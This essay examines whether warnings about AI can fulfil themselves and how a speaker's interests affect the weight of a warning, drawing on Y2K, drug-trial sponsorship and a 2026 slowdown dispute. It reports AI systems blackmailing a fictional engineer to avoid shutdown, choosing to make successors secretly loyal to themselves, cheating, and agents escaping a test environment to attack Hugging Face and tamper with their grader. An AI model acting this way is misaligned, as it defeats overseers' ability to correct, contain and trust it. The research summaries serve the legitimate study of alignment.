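Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with a set of small language models. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Others learned from ordinary text plus computer-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the text when the researchers spread them throughout training.

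The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Of the questions, 2,671 were based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. The added documents depicted the same scenarios as these questions, with roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and were held out, meaning no documents were written about them.

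They also tested the models after *post-training*, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned option:

| What the model learned from | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
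| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The comparison between the first two rows bears most directly on warnings because it concerns text that people had actually written. Removing that text cut the share of misaligned answers by 14 percentage points on the main questions and 18 on the held-out ones. After post-training, the gap on the main questions was between four and ten points, depending on how the researchers introduced the model to its task.

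However, the filter was very broad. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, including every document that mentioned OpenAI, the film computer HAL 9000 or the safety group MIRI, and every document that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". It removed a news story about the Pentagon's ethical guidelines for AI along with science fiction and safety research. The experiment therefore can't show whether warnings, films or company news caused the difference.

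Guessing, or a bias towards one answer position, may also account for some of the gap. The researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that guessed or always picked the first answer would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest position bias, which would have pulled its score towards 50%. That bias was modest for most versions of the questions, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

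The 51% is also harder to interpret because a model that guessed at random would score about the same. Adding documents about badly behaved AI throughout training raised misaligned answers by only six points, to that 51%, and had no effect on the held-out questions. But when the researchers added such documents only in the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned option 74% of the time, and 68% on the held-out questions, which is too often to be explained by guessing. Stories about badly behaved AI can therefore make a small model give worse answers. Their timing mattered more than their number in this experiment, since the late version used about a tenth as many. Warnings on the internet are scattered through a model's training text, so the result from adding documents throughout training is probably the better guide to their effect.

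After post-training, the model exposed to bad behaviour throughout training now did better than the ordinary one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Models exposed to it late didn't improve in this way. The online post that first presented *Alignment Pretraining* used fewer documents and added the bad examples late, and its misbehaving model also remained worse than the ordinary one after post-training. The post also reported that further training on harmless coding and quiz questions undid much of the improvement from post-training, but the later paper didn't find this.

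The good examples had the largest and most consistent effect. A reader of the post guessed that much of this effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions. Some of the researchers' other results fit this guess, because general fiction about kind and reliable AI helped much less. The low score on held-out questions counts against the most extreme version of this objection, though those questions also concerned deception and the pursuit of power.

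All these models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers had the resources for only one full training run for each mixture of text. They also measured only which answer a model selected, and the model might act differently if it had a task and the means to misbehave.

### Does the effect survive in larger models?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a partial replication. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial systems, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour and another on 230,000 about bad behaviour. They trained a third copy on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

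On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps. The pattern did not hold on more realistic tests. The copies that had seen good and bad behaviour scored about the same on five of the seven kinds of conversation tested. The "good" copy did better in a blackmail scenario, and the "bad" copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the copy with no added documents. In tests where the models had to carry out tasks, the averages did not differ significantly.

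The copy trained on descriptions of bad AI did no worse than the copy trained on neither kind of document, which is evidence against the claim that such descriptions reliably produce bad AI. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject more prominent, which could help a model learn good behaviour later. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

Another experiment shows how easily later training can override description. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about an invented world in which dispatchers choose crews for trading ships. In one set of documents the dispatchers followed an egalitarian charter, and in another they maximised profit. The models were then given 8,192 worked examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, a model trained on the charter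 documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

Changing just 164 of the worked examples to favour profit reduced that figure to 13%. The model still recited the charter and endorsed it when asked. The result suggests that developers can overcome a great deal of unhelpful text with a few clear examples, and that a few bad examples could undo the benefit of uplifting stories, although Baines and colleagues weren't testing warnings about AI.

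Anthropic has had more success with such stories. In its tests, some older Claude models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on fictional stories about AI characters who behaved well, together with documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through further training.

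Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned its bad expectations from science fiction. They point out that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were falling back on a general idea of how AIs act. This is suggestive, but they didn't train a model without the science fiction to see whether it would still resort to blackmail. The success of the good stories doesn't show that science fiction was the cause either, since a remedy can work without undoing the cause, as aspirin does with a headache.

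The news coverage was less cautious, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). In the technical account, the fiction did harm only because safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, hadn't taught the model how to behave when it could use tools and act on its own. On that account, Anthropic could have prevented the blackmail by improving the safety training, even if the fiction had stayed the same.

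### Should people stop writing warnings?

The AI Futures Project has a stake in this question because critics told the group that its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems turn against their developers, might help cause what it described. Tice and colleagues used the scenario as a source for some of their test questions.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining text has much less influence than what developers reward in post-training. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake documents that described Claude as a habitual cheat. Claude then cheated more, but further training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group expects post-training to become even more important as companies spend more computing power on it.

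This argument is good when post-training covers the situations a model will meet, but weaker when the training leaves gaps, where Kutasov and colleagues think older expectations return. So the disagreement depends largely on how completely developers can train a model for unfamiliar situations, and none of these experiments measures that.

The group also says that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of text. That seems right, and it matters to an author deciding whether to publish. But the text as a whole could still be harmful, just as car exhaust is harmful even though each car adds a negligible amount.

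Its most practical argument is that silence would be a poor remedy even if warnings did have a serious effect. Nobody could stop everyone from discussing dangerous AI, but developers can change what they train on. Like deposit insurance, changing the training data would leave people free to talk while preventing the talk from doing damage.

In the discussion of the original post, one of the researchers expected that filtering out such text would make a model much worse at reasoning about AI, and so less useful to safety researchers and policymakers. Adding good examples avoids that problem, but in Tice and colleagues' experiments it lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

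Changing the text may not remove the hazard either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument that a misaligned AGI might seek power doesn't depend on the system having encountered the idea in a story. If they are right, warnings could make the danger somewhat worse without being its source.

### The arms race version

Warnings can also influence the people who build and buy AI. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race and of existential risk leads to weaker safety standards, which then leave the United States less secure. Their argument has roughly four steps:

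1. Governments haven't agreed how much risk from AI the public should accept.
2. AI companies and safety organisations fill the gap with their own standards, which they justify by a race with China and the danger of an existential catastrophe.
3. Military and government agencies therefore adopt AI systems that wouldn't meet established safety standards.
4. The systems fail, or enemies exploit their flaws, and the country ends up weaker.

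Khlaaf and West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, a level of risk he believed people routinely accept. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and the public's representatives should decide how much risk to take.

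The first step is well documented, and so is the talk described in the second. Some companies also use established engineering terms such as "safety case" more loosely than safety engineers do, which supports Khlaaf and West's account. The evidence for the causal links is much weaker. Agencies might have bought the same systems because companies lobbied them, because the systems looked useful, or because officials wanted to cut costs. To show that the talk made a difference, one would need to compare similar purchases in places or periods with more and less of it. The fourth step is mostly a prediction, and Khlaaf and West say only that faster adoption "may be" what puts the United States at a disadvantage.

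Starr's example fits poorly with the causal claim. He developed his standards during a real nuclear arms race, so fear of a rival doesn't always make people abandon such standards. The example does support the view that governments can set strict limits even while they compete.

It would also help to separate the two kinds of talk. A politician who says that America must beat China is asking developers to hurry. Many people who warn of extinction want them to slow down or stop. If standards have fallen because of the race, that may count against the first message and say little about the second. (Some people deliver both, which makes their influence harder to untangle.)

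Other social versions of the claim are more speculative. A contributor to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggests that *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay predicting a race to superintelligence, partly caused Project Stargate, the data-centre venture that President Trump announced in January 2025. The essay may have helped win political support for the project, but it can't have started the plan, because newspapers reported on an OpenAI supercomputer project called Stargate in March 2024, about two months before the essay appeared.

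Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies Merton's bank run to AI more generally. He argues that people's expectations of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such a system exists. This is possible, but he uses historical comparisons to illustrate mechanisms and doesn't measure how strong those mechanisms are. He also points out that people who foresee a danger may organise against it. Scenarios that leave this out can make disaster look more likely than it is.

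### Warnings that defeat themselves

Merton called this reverse case a "suicidal" prophecy, one that changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. If a forecaster warns that a river will flood the streets and the town builds a wall in time, her forecast will turn out to be wrong. Residents who never saw the water reach the wall may think her warning was unnecessary.

The best-known modern example is the Year 2000 problem. To save memory, early programmers often stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. During the 1990s, experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail when the date changed. Governments and companies checked and repaired their systems, and one widely quoted estimate put the worldwide cost at about $300 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded the problem had been a hoax.

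That conclusion didn't follow. Suppose that there was a 90% chance of a quiet New Year if the problem was serious and the repairs were good, and a 99% chance if the problem had always been trivial. (These numbers are also invented.)

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

The quiet night was therefore almost no evidence either that the problem had been trivial or that the repairs had prevented a disaster. The absence of a disaster can't by itself show that a precaution worked, because anyone could then claim credit for any disaster that hasn't happened.

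Faults that escaped repair show that the millennium bug was real and could hurt people. In late December 1999, thousands of card terminals in British shops stopped working because they couldn't process dates in the new year. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Some organisations had also found faults in advance by setting their clocks forward. These cases don't show that the bug would have shut down a country.

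The best evidence that experts exaggerated the Y2K risk comes from places that did much less to prepare. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that Italy, Russia and South Korea had made far smaller efforts than the English-speaking countries and had hardly any more trouble. Many small businesses and American schools had also done little and had no serious problems when 2000 began. If the bug had been as dangerous as the most extreme warnings suggested, some of them should have had serious failures.

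This comparison is much better evidence than the quiet night alone, but the two groups weren't alike. Some of the countries that spent less also relied less on old, custom-built software. They avoided trouble partly because of other people's caution, since they could buy programs that manufacturers had already repaired, and engineers who started late could copy solutions that others had paid for.

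The comparison is fairly good evidence that many ordinary systems, such as a school's library catalogue, could have been repaired after they failed. It is weaker evidence about a large bank's central records, where a few days of errors might have been very expensive. It is reasonable to conclude that the hazard was real, the repairs prevented some harm, and a good deal of the money was probably wasted, though the amount is hard to estimate.

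The Year 2000 problem had a fixed date and affected many organisations, some of which did almost nothing, so their outcomes could be compared with those of organisations that prepared. A worldwide pause in AI development would allow no such comparison. If the pause worked, its critics and supporters could still disagree about whether it had prevented a catastrophe or there had never been any danger.

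Settling the matter would require evidence about the hazard itself, such as the faults engineers found before 2000 by setting computer clocks forward. A computer that crashed in one of those tests was very likely to crash when the date arrived. Tests that give AI systems a chance to misbehave are the nearest equivalent, but they are harder to interpret because a model that blackmails a fictional engineer might behave differently with a real one.

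## What follows if the people who warn of a risk profit from the remedy?

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the speaker profits from the remedy. How much weaker depends mainly on how likely she would have been to give it if there were no danger.

A town lies below a steep slope, and its council wants to know whether the slope is unstable enough to cause a serious landslide. About 200 of every 1,000 similar slopes elsewhere are that unstable and the other 800 are not, so the probability for this slope is 0.20.

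### The geologist and the wall company

A retired geologist with nothing to gain inspects the slope. She would warn about 80% of unstable slopes and, because she sometimes makes mistakes, about 10% of stable ones. Across the 1,000 slopes she would give 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms. If she warns the council, the probability that its slope is unstable rises to:

160 ÷ (160 + 80) ≈ 0.67

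Now suppose the warning comes instead from a company that builds retaining walls. It would warn about 90% of unstable slopes and 60% of stable ones, which means 180 correct warnings and 480 false alarms:

180 ÷ (180 + 480) ≈ 0.27

The company misses fewer unstable slopes than the geologist does, but its warning is much weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against her 8, because it raises many more false alarms. A salesman who sent the same letter to every town with a hill would warn about all 1,000 slopes whether or not they were unstable, so his letter would leave the probability that a slope is unstable at 0.20.

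Suppose the council at first takes the company's engineer for an independent expert and raises its estimate to 0.67. A councillor then finds out who pays him. The council should lower its estimate to 0.27, or to 0.20 if he would have given the warning whatever the slope's condition. This large drop only removes confidence that the council had gained from his warning, so it isn't good news about the slope, though it can feel that way.

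A councillor who says "he sells walls, so the slope must be safe" is putting the probability that the slope is unstable below 0.20. She would be right only if the engineer were anti-reliable, meaning more likely to warn about a stable slope than an unstable one. It's hard to see why he would be, because even if greed gives him a reason to warn about stable slopes, it gives him no reason to keep quiet about unstable ones.

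Warnings from several interested speakers can be stronger evidence than a warning from one. If a second wall company makes its own inspection, with the same error rates, and also warns, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.36. It stays at 0.27 if the second company only copied the first one's report.

### Silence, and warnings that cost the speaker

Suppose the wall company inspects the slope and doesn't recommend a wall. It would stay silent about 10% of unstable slopes and 40% of stable ones, or 20 and 320 of the 1,000:

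20 ÷ (20 + 320) ≈ 0.06

So the company's silence is good evidence that the slope is safe. It is almost as reassuring as the geologist's silence, which would lower the probability to 0.05. This holds only if the company looked at the slope and had a chance to speak. If it already had all the work it could take, it may have stayed silent for that reason.

A warning can also go against the speaker's interest. A developer owns fifty unsold houses directly below the slope. She would admit the danger for only 30% of unstable slopes, but she would almost never raise a false alarm, say for 2% of stable ones. That makes 60 correct warnings and 16 false alarms:

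60 ÷ (60 + 16) ≈ 0.79

Her warning is stronger evidence than the geologist's, even though she would usually hide the danger.

| Who inspects the slope | Warns if unstable | Warns if stable | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired geologist | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Wall company | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Salesman who warns everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | (never silent) |
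| Developer with unsold houses | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

This is compatible with Klement's point that losing donations over a position doesn't show that a politician is right. The developer's losses are a good reason to think that she means what she says, but they are evidence about the slope only because she has probably seen a survey. If she had dreamed about a landslide, her warning would cost her just as much but would be no evidence about the slope. The council should also check that she really stands to lose, since she may already have sold the houses and now hope to buy the neighbouring land cheaply.

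The result in this example depends mostly on the company's 60% rate of false alarms, which nobody could work out just from knowing that the company sells walls. The council would have to check how many of the slopes the company had warned about in the past turned out to be stable.

### When the motive stops mattering, and when it doesn't

Suppose the company hands over its complete survey, and the council's own engineer checks the measurements and the reasoning. The company's profits then no longer matter, because the council can follow C. S. Lewis's rule and check the argument itself. The geologist's warning would also add no evidence if she had seen only the same survey.

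The exception is *selective reporting*, showing people only the evidence that favours one conclusion. Suppose the company produces the records of three boreholes that all hit loose clay, and the council's engineer confirms that the records are accurate. Suppose also that each borehole independently has a one-in-two chance of hitting loose clay on an unstable slope and a one-in-ten chance on a stable one.

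If the company drilled only three holes, the evidence is very strong. The chance of hitting clay every time is 0.125 on an unstable slope and 0.001 on a stable one. That likelihood ratio of 125 raises the probability that the slope is unstable from 0.20 to 0.97. But the company might have drilled thirty holes and reported only three. It would almost certainly find at least three with clay on an unstable slope, and would have a 59% chance of doing so on a stable one. The ratio is then about 1.7, and the probability rises only to 0.30.

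Nothing is wrong with the three records, so checking them more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem. The company's motive matters here because it bears on evidence the council hasn't seen. It gives the council a reason to ask how many holes the company drilled and to see the rest of the records.

People can select speakers in the same way. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) points out that a lawyer will look for experts who support her side. A juror may therefore discount what such an expert says without thinking the expert is biased. The expert may be honest and competent, but the juror has reason for doubt because the lawyer could have spoken to ten others first.

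### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have good measurements of how financial interests affect evidence, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

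Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The review's estimate for favourable results on side effects, a ratio of 1.37, was much less certain. It came from only four papers, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

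The sponsored studies were no sloppier than the others by the usual checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Cochrane concludes that the standard tools for assessing bias can't explain the difference. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists several ways the reviewers said a sponsor can influence a study, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report, and how much "spin" they put on the conclusions.

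A dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy, shows how much the choice of research question matters. In 1996 researchers without a commercial sponsor pooled earlier trials and concluded that the herb helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then conducted a trial and concluded that the herb didn't work for major depression. A critic replied that Pfizer had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's strongest supporters didn't expect it to help. Both conclusions could be correct because they may apply to different patients, which a reader couldn't learn from checking Pfizer's arithmetic alone.

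That example comes from Oostrom (2024), *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, which addresses a weakness in comparisons like Cochrane's. Companies might get better results because they test better drugs, or because they test them against worse ones. Oostrom, an economist, found that they do both. To remove these effects, Oostrom compared antidepressant and antipsychotic trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials that Wyeth didn't fund alone.

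Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Most of this difference seems to have come from trials going unpublished. Trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and this pattern was much weaker for drugs whose makers weren't involved. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials explain between half and nine-tenths of the effect, depending on how many are missing. Observable features of the trials, such as dosage and the patients' age, explained about 4%, though with a very wide margin of error.

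This is the borehole problem, and medicine has adopted a similar solution. Since 2005 many leading journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, so that readers can find out how many trials took place. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after the rule came in. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

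Regulators also see trials that never reach a journal. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Journals reported all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants in line with the FDA's conclusions, but only 7 of the 15 negative trials.

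The consequences were smaller than those numbers suggest. The average benefit of the newer drugs was 0.29 standard deviations according to the journals and 0.24 according to the FDA's files, an exaggeration of about a fifth. For older antidepressants, Turner and colleagues put the exaggeration at 0.10. If the FDA's figure is right, a reader who believed the journals would have been wrong by 0.05. A cynic who decided that the newer drugs were useless because companies had paid for the research would have been wrong by 0.24. (The FDA's figure may itself be a little high, since a complete set of trials can still share flaws in design.)

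So a financial interest predicts a bias of a certain size, but it's a poor guide to whether a particular claim is false. The bias also doesn't always appear where people expect it. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed animal research on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, and found smaller benefits in the industry's own studies. Perhaps companies wanted accurate results at that stage, because they lose a lot of money when a drug that doesn't work goes into human trials. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others.

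A sponsor's trial that goes badly for its own product resembles the developer's warning. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor. An unfavourable result from a sponsor therefore deserves attention, because it is more surprising than another favourable one.

### Selling sickness

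A drug company can profit by persuading people that they have the disease its product treats. In *Selling sickness*, Moynihan, Heath and Henry (2002) called this *disease mongering*, by which they meant widening the boundaries of treatable illness to enlarge the market for treatment. They described informal alliances of company staff, doctors and patient groups that presented a condition as common, serious and treatable, and played down the chance that it would pass without treatment. They accepted that everyone involved might have honourable motives.

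Disease mongering combines the motive and constructivist versions of the claim, because companies that sell treatments gain when experts widen the definition of a disease. Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, looked for this combination in 16 publications by American and international panels defining common diseases. Ten proposed changes that would count more people as ill, one proposed a change that would count fewer, and the effect of the other five was unclear. None included a rigorous assessment of the harm a wider definition might do.

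Among the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had financial ties to drug or device companies. The panel that invented "pre-hypertension", a category for people whose blood pressure is slightly raised, had eleven members. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold blood pressure drugs, each had ties to eight of them.

Industry ties and wider definitions often occur together in these figures, but this doesn't establish that the ties caused the widening, because there were hardly any panels without ties to compare. The differences between panels don't suggest a simple relationship either. On the only panel that narrowed a definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties. The rheumatoid arthritis panel widened its definition, though fewer than half of its members had ties.

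A wider definition can also be right. The blood pressure panel's stated reason was that people with slightly raised pressure had a higher risk of later complications, and researchers can test that claim without knowing who paid the panel. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* accepts that early diagnosis of high blood pressure can improve people's health, but warns that treating mild cases of conditions such as restless legs syndrome may do more harm than good. The same motive could explain both, as with stomach and thyroid screening in Korea.

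Financial interests are more clearly associated with what people leave out. Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis*, examined 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests that companies sell to healthy people, including full-body MRI scans. Of these posts, 87% mentioned benefits and 15% mentioned harms. The odds that a post mentioned harms were about a quarter as high when the account holder had a financial interest. Doctors mentioned harms more often than other individuals did. Even if every benefit mentioned were real, someone who read only these posts could get a misleading picture of the test.

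### Bootleggers and Baptists

Warnings often come from coalitions of people who stand to gain from the remedy and people who don't. The economist Bruce Yandle gave such coalitions their usual name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he had taken a government job reviewing proposed regulations, and he expected businesses to welcome his help in getting rid of expensive ones, but some were afraid that he would succeed.

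Yandle's explanation starts from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argues that many regulations are supported both by people with a sincere public concern and by a business that profits from the proposed solution. He later concluded, according to the Cato Institute, that social regulation tends to last when both groups demand it.

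The existence of bootleggers doesn't show that Baptists are insincere or that drinking on Sundays is harmless, so a critic who exposes the bootleggers has still not answered the Baptists' arguments. But the Baptists' sincerity doesn't prove much either. If a Baptist would want bars closed on Sundays whatever the effects on health or crime, his support for the law isn't evidence of those effects, even though he earns nothing from it. In this he is like the salesman who sends every town the same letter. The retired geologist's warning was valuable because she would probably have kept quiet about a stable slope, and her lack of a financial stake was only one reason to expect that.

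The bootleggers' support is more useful as evidence about the remedy than about the hazard. If drinking is the problem, a town could tax alcohol, close the bars or arrest the bootleggers. Baptists might support any of these, but bootleggers will support only the measures that hurt their competitors. So when a profitable business backs a rule, it's worth asking who would benefit from the alternatives. The rule may be badly designed even if its supporters are right about the size of the hazard.

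Yandle offers examples of his theory rather than a test of it. Almost any regulation helps some business, so a critic who looks for a bootlegger will usually find one, whether the regulation is sensible or not. Finding one is therefore weak evidence against the regulation. The evidence is stronger if the business wrote the regulation, or if part of it protects the business and does nothing for the public.

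### People who deny a risk can have motives too

People can profit from the absence of a remedy as well as from the remedy itself. From the 1950s onwards, American tobacco companies, which had an obvious financial interest in selling cigarettes, publicly disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. That interest was larger than anything cancer researchers stood to gain from their warnings, so someone who examined only the researchers' interests would have missed it.

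*Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of motive across 500 studies of how eating meat affects health. Of the 63 studies that the meat industry funded, 75% reached favourable conclusions about meat and only one was unfavourable. Among independently funded studies, 10% were favourable and 61% unfavourable.

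This gap is far larger than the one Cochrane found in medicine, but it probably isn't all bias. Teimouri and colleagues counted a conclusion as favourable if it said that meat had increased nutritional value. A study that finds a lot of iron in beef and a study that links bacon to cancer may both be accurate, but the industry can influence the overall picture by paying for more studies of iron. A reader who wants to know about cancer should look for studies of cancer, whoever paid for them, and check whether any are missing.

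In the landslide example, the developer has a reason to deny the danger. If she says nothing, or assures the council that the slope is safe, the probability falls only from 0.20 to 0.15, because she would have said the same about most unstable slopes. Now suppose the wall company warns and the developer reassures, each after a separate inspection. The two likelihood ratios nearly cancel:

1.5 × (0.70 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 1.07

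The probability ends up at 0.21, almost unchanged. The council could spend months investigating both sides' finances and learn hardly anything about the slope, so it would do better to pay for its own boreholes.

### Applying the charge to oneself

Few people discount their own side's experts as heavily as their opponents'. Ballantyne uses *debunking* to mean attributing a bias to someone and giving her word less weight for that reason, which he thinks is sometimes reasonable. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that your own is right, because parents seldom judge their children's playing impartially.

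Ballantyne then supposes that the father is a professional judge of such contests, specially trained to avoid favouritism. His being Aksel's father is then no longer enough to show that he is biased. People who want to dismiss an opponent tend to notice whatever might have distorted her judgement, and rarely look for anything, such as training, that might have corrected it.

They also make an exception for themselves, which psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. We judge other people's bias by what they do and what they stand to gain, but we judge our own by looking inward, which usually doesn't reveal it. We also tend to assume that we see things as they are, so we think something must be wrong with a well-informed person who disagrees with us. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq saw self-interest as a greater influence on him than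 supporters of the decision did.

Ballantyne compares us to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning without her noticing. She shouldn't trust her fuel calculations merely because they seem correct, so she needs an oxygen detector. Likewise, someone who knows about the blind spot shouldn't trust her own feeling of being fair. Trying harder may not help, since people who deliberately argue against their first judgement sometimes end up more convinced of it.

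He concludes that dismissing people who disagree with us is justified less often than we would like, so we should hold many of our controversial opinions less confidently. A councillor who dismisses the wall company because of its profits should therefore consider her own motives. If she has promised not to raise taxes, for example, she has a reason to want the slope to be stable.

Ballantyne's argument is strongest when people have to guess at one another's motives. He grants that some cases are easy, such as climate scientists paid by the oil industry, and the medical research suggests a way to deal with some harder ones. Cochrane's reviewers and Oostrom sorted studies by sponsor and counted the results, without having to judge anyone's sincerity. This is close to the impersonal method that Ballantyne hopes for. However, the counts apply to sponsored studies as a group and can't identify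 which ones misled their readers. They justify moderately discounting all sponsored studies, but accusing a particular researcher requires evidence about that researcher's work. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, likewise says that a conflict of interest implies a risk of influence but doesn't indicate actual wrongdoing.

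## How do these distinctions apply to the 2026 dispute over AI companies' warnings?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, called for their industry to slow down. Many critics replied that the companies stood to profit from a slowdown, and some also said that there was no danger.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software when about 1,200 of them escaped from the test environment. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of the agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the program grading them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* quotes his accusation that Anthropic and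 OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government support, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

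Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that he also postponed his company's initial public offering until 2027, citing safety. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, including government power to block unsafe training and a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a new model may help to build the next one. Anthropic had already imposed a 14-day wait on itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also just held an IPO at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

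### Who denied the danger?

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, is probably the best-known critic of Amodei's motives. In his reply to the September essay, quoted in Townhall (2026), he told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and of wanting official approval to replace product liability. He said that refusing to act alone would reveal a bid for *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

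None of this denies the danger. Sacks admitted that he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories, and said he would support a slowdown if their unreleased models were frightening enough. Freedom Bunker reports that in May 2025 he called mass unemployment and the loss of control over AI "legitimate things to worry about". He first judged that the companies had hyped these risks far beyond the evidence, and then asked why. C. S. Lewis recommended that order, but saying that there is no evidence is not the same as showing that there is none. Someone who agreed with Sacks in 2025 would also need to reconsider the evidence after the attack on Hugging Face.

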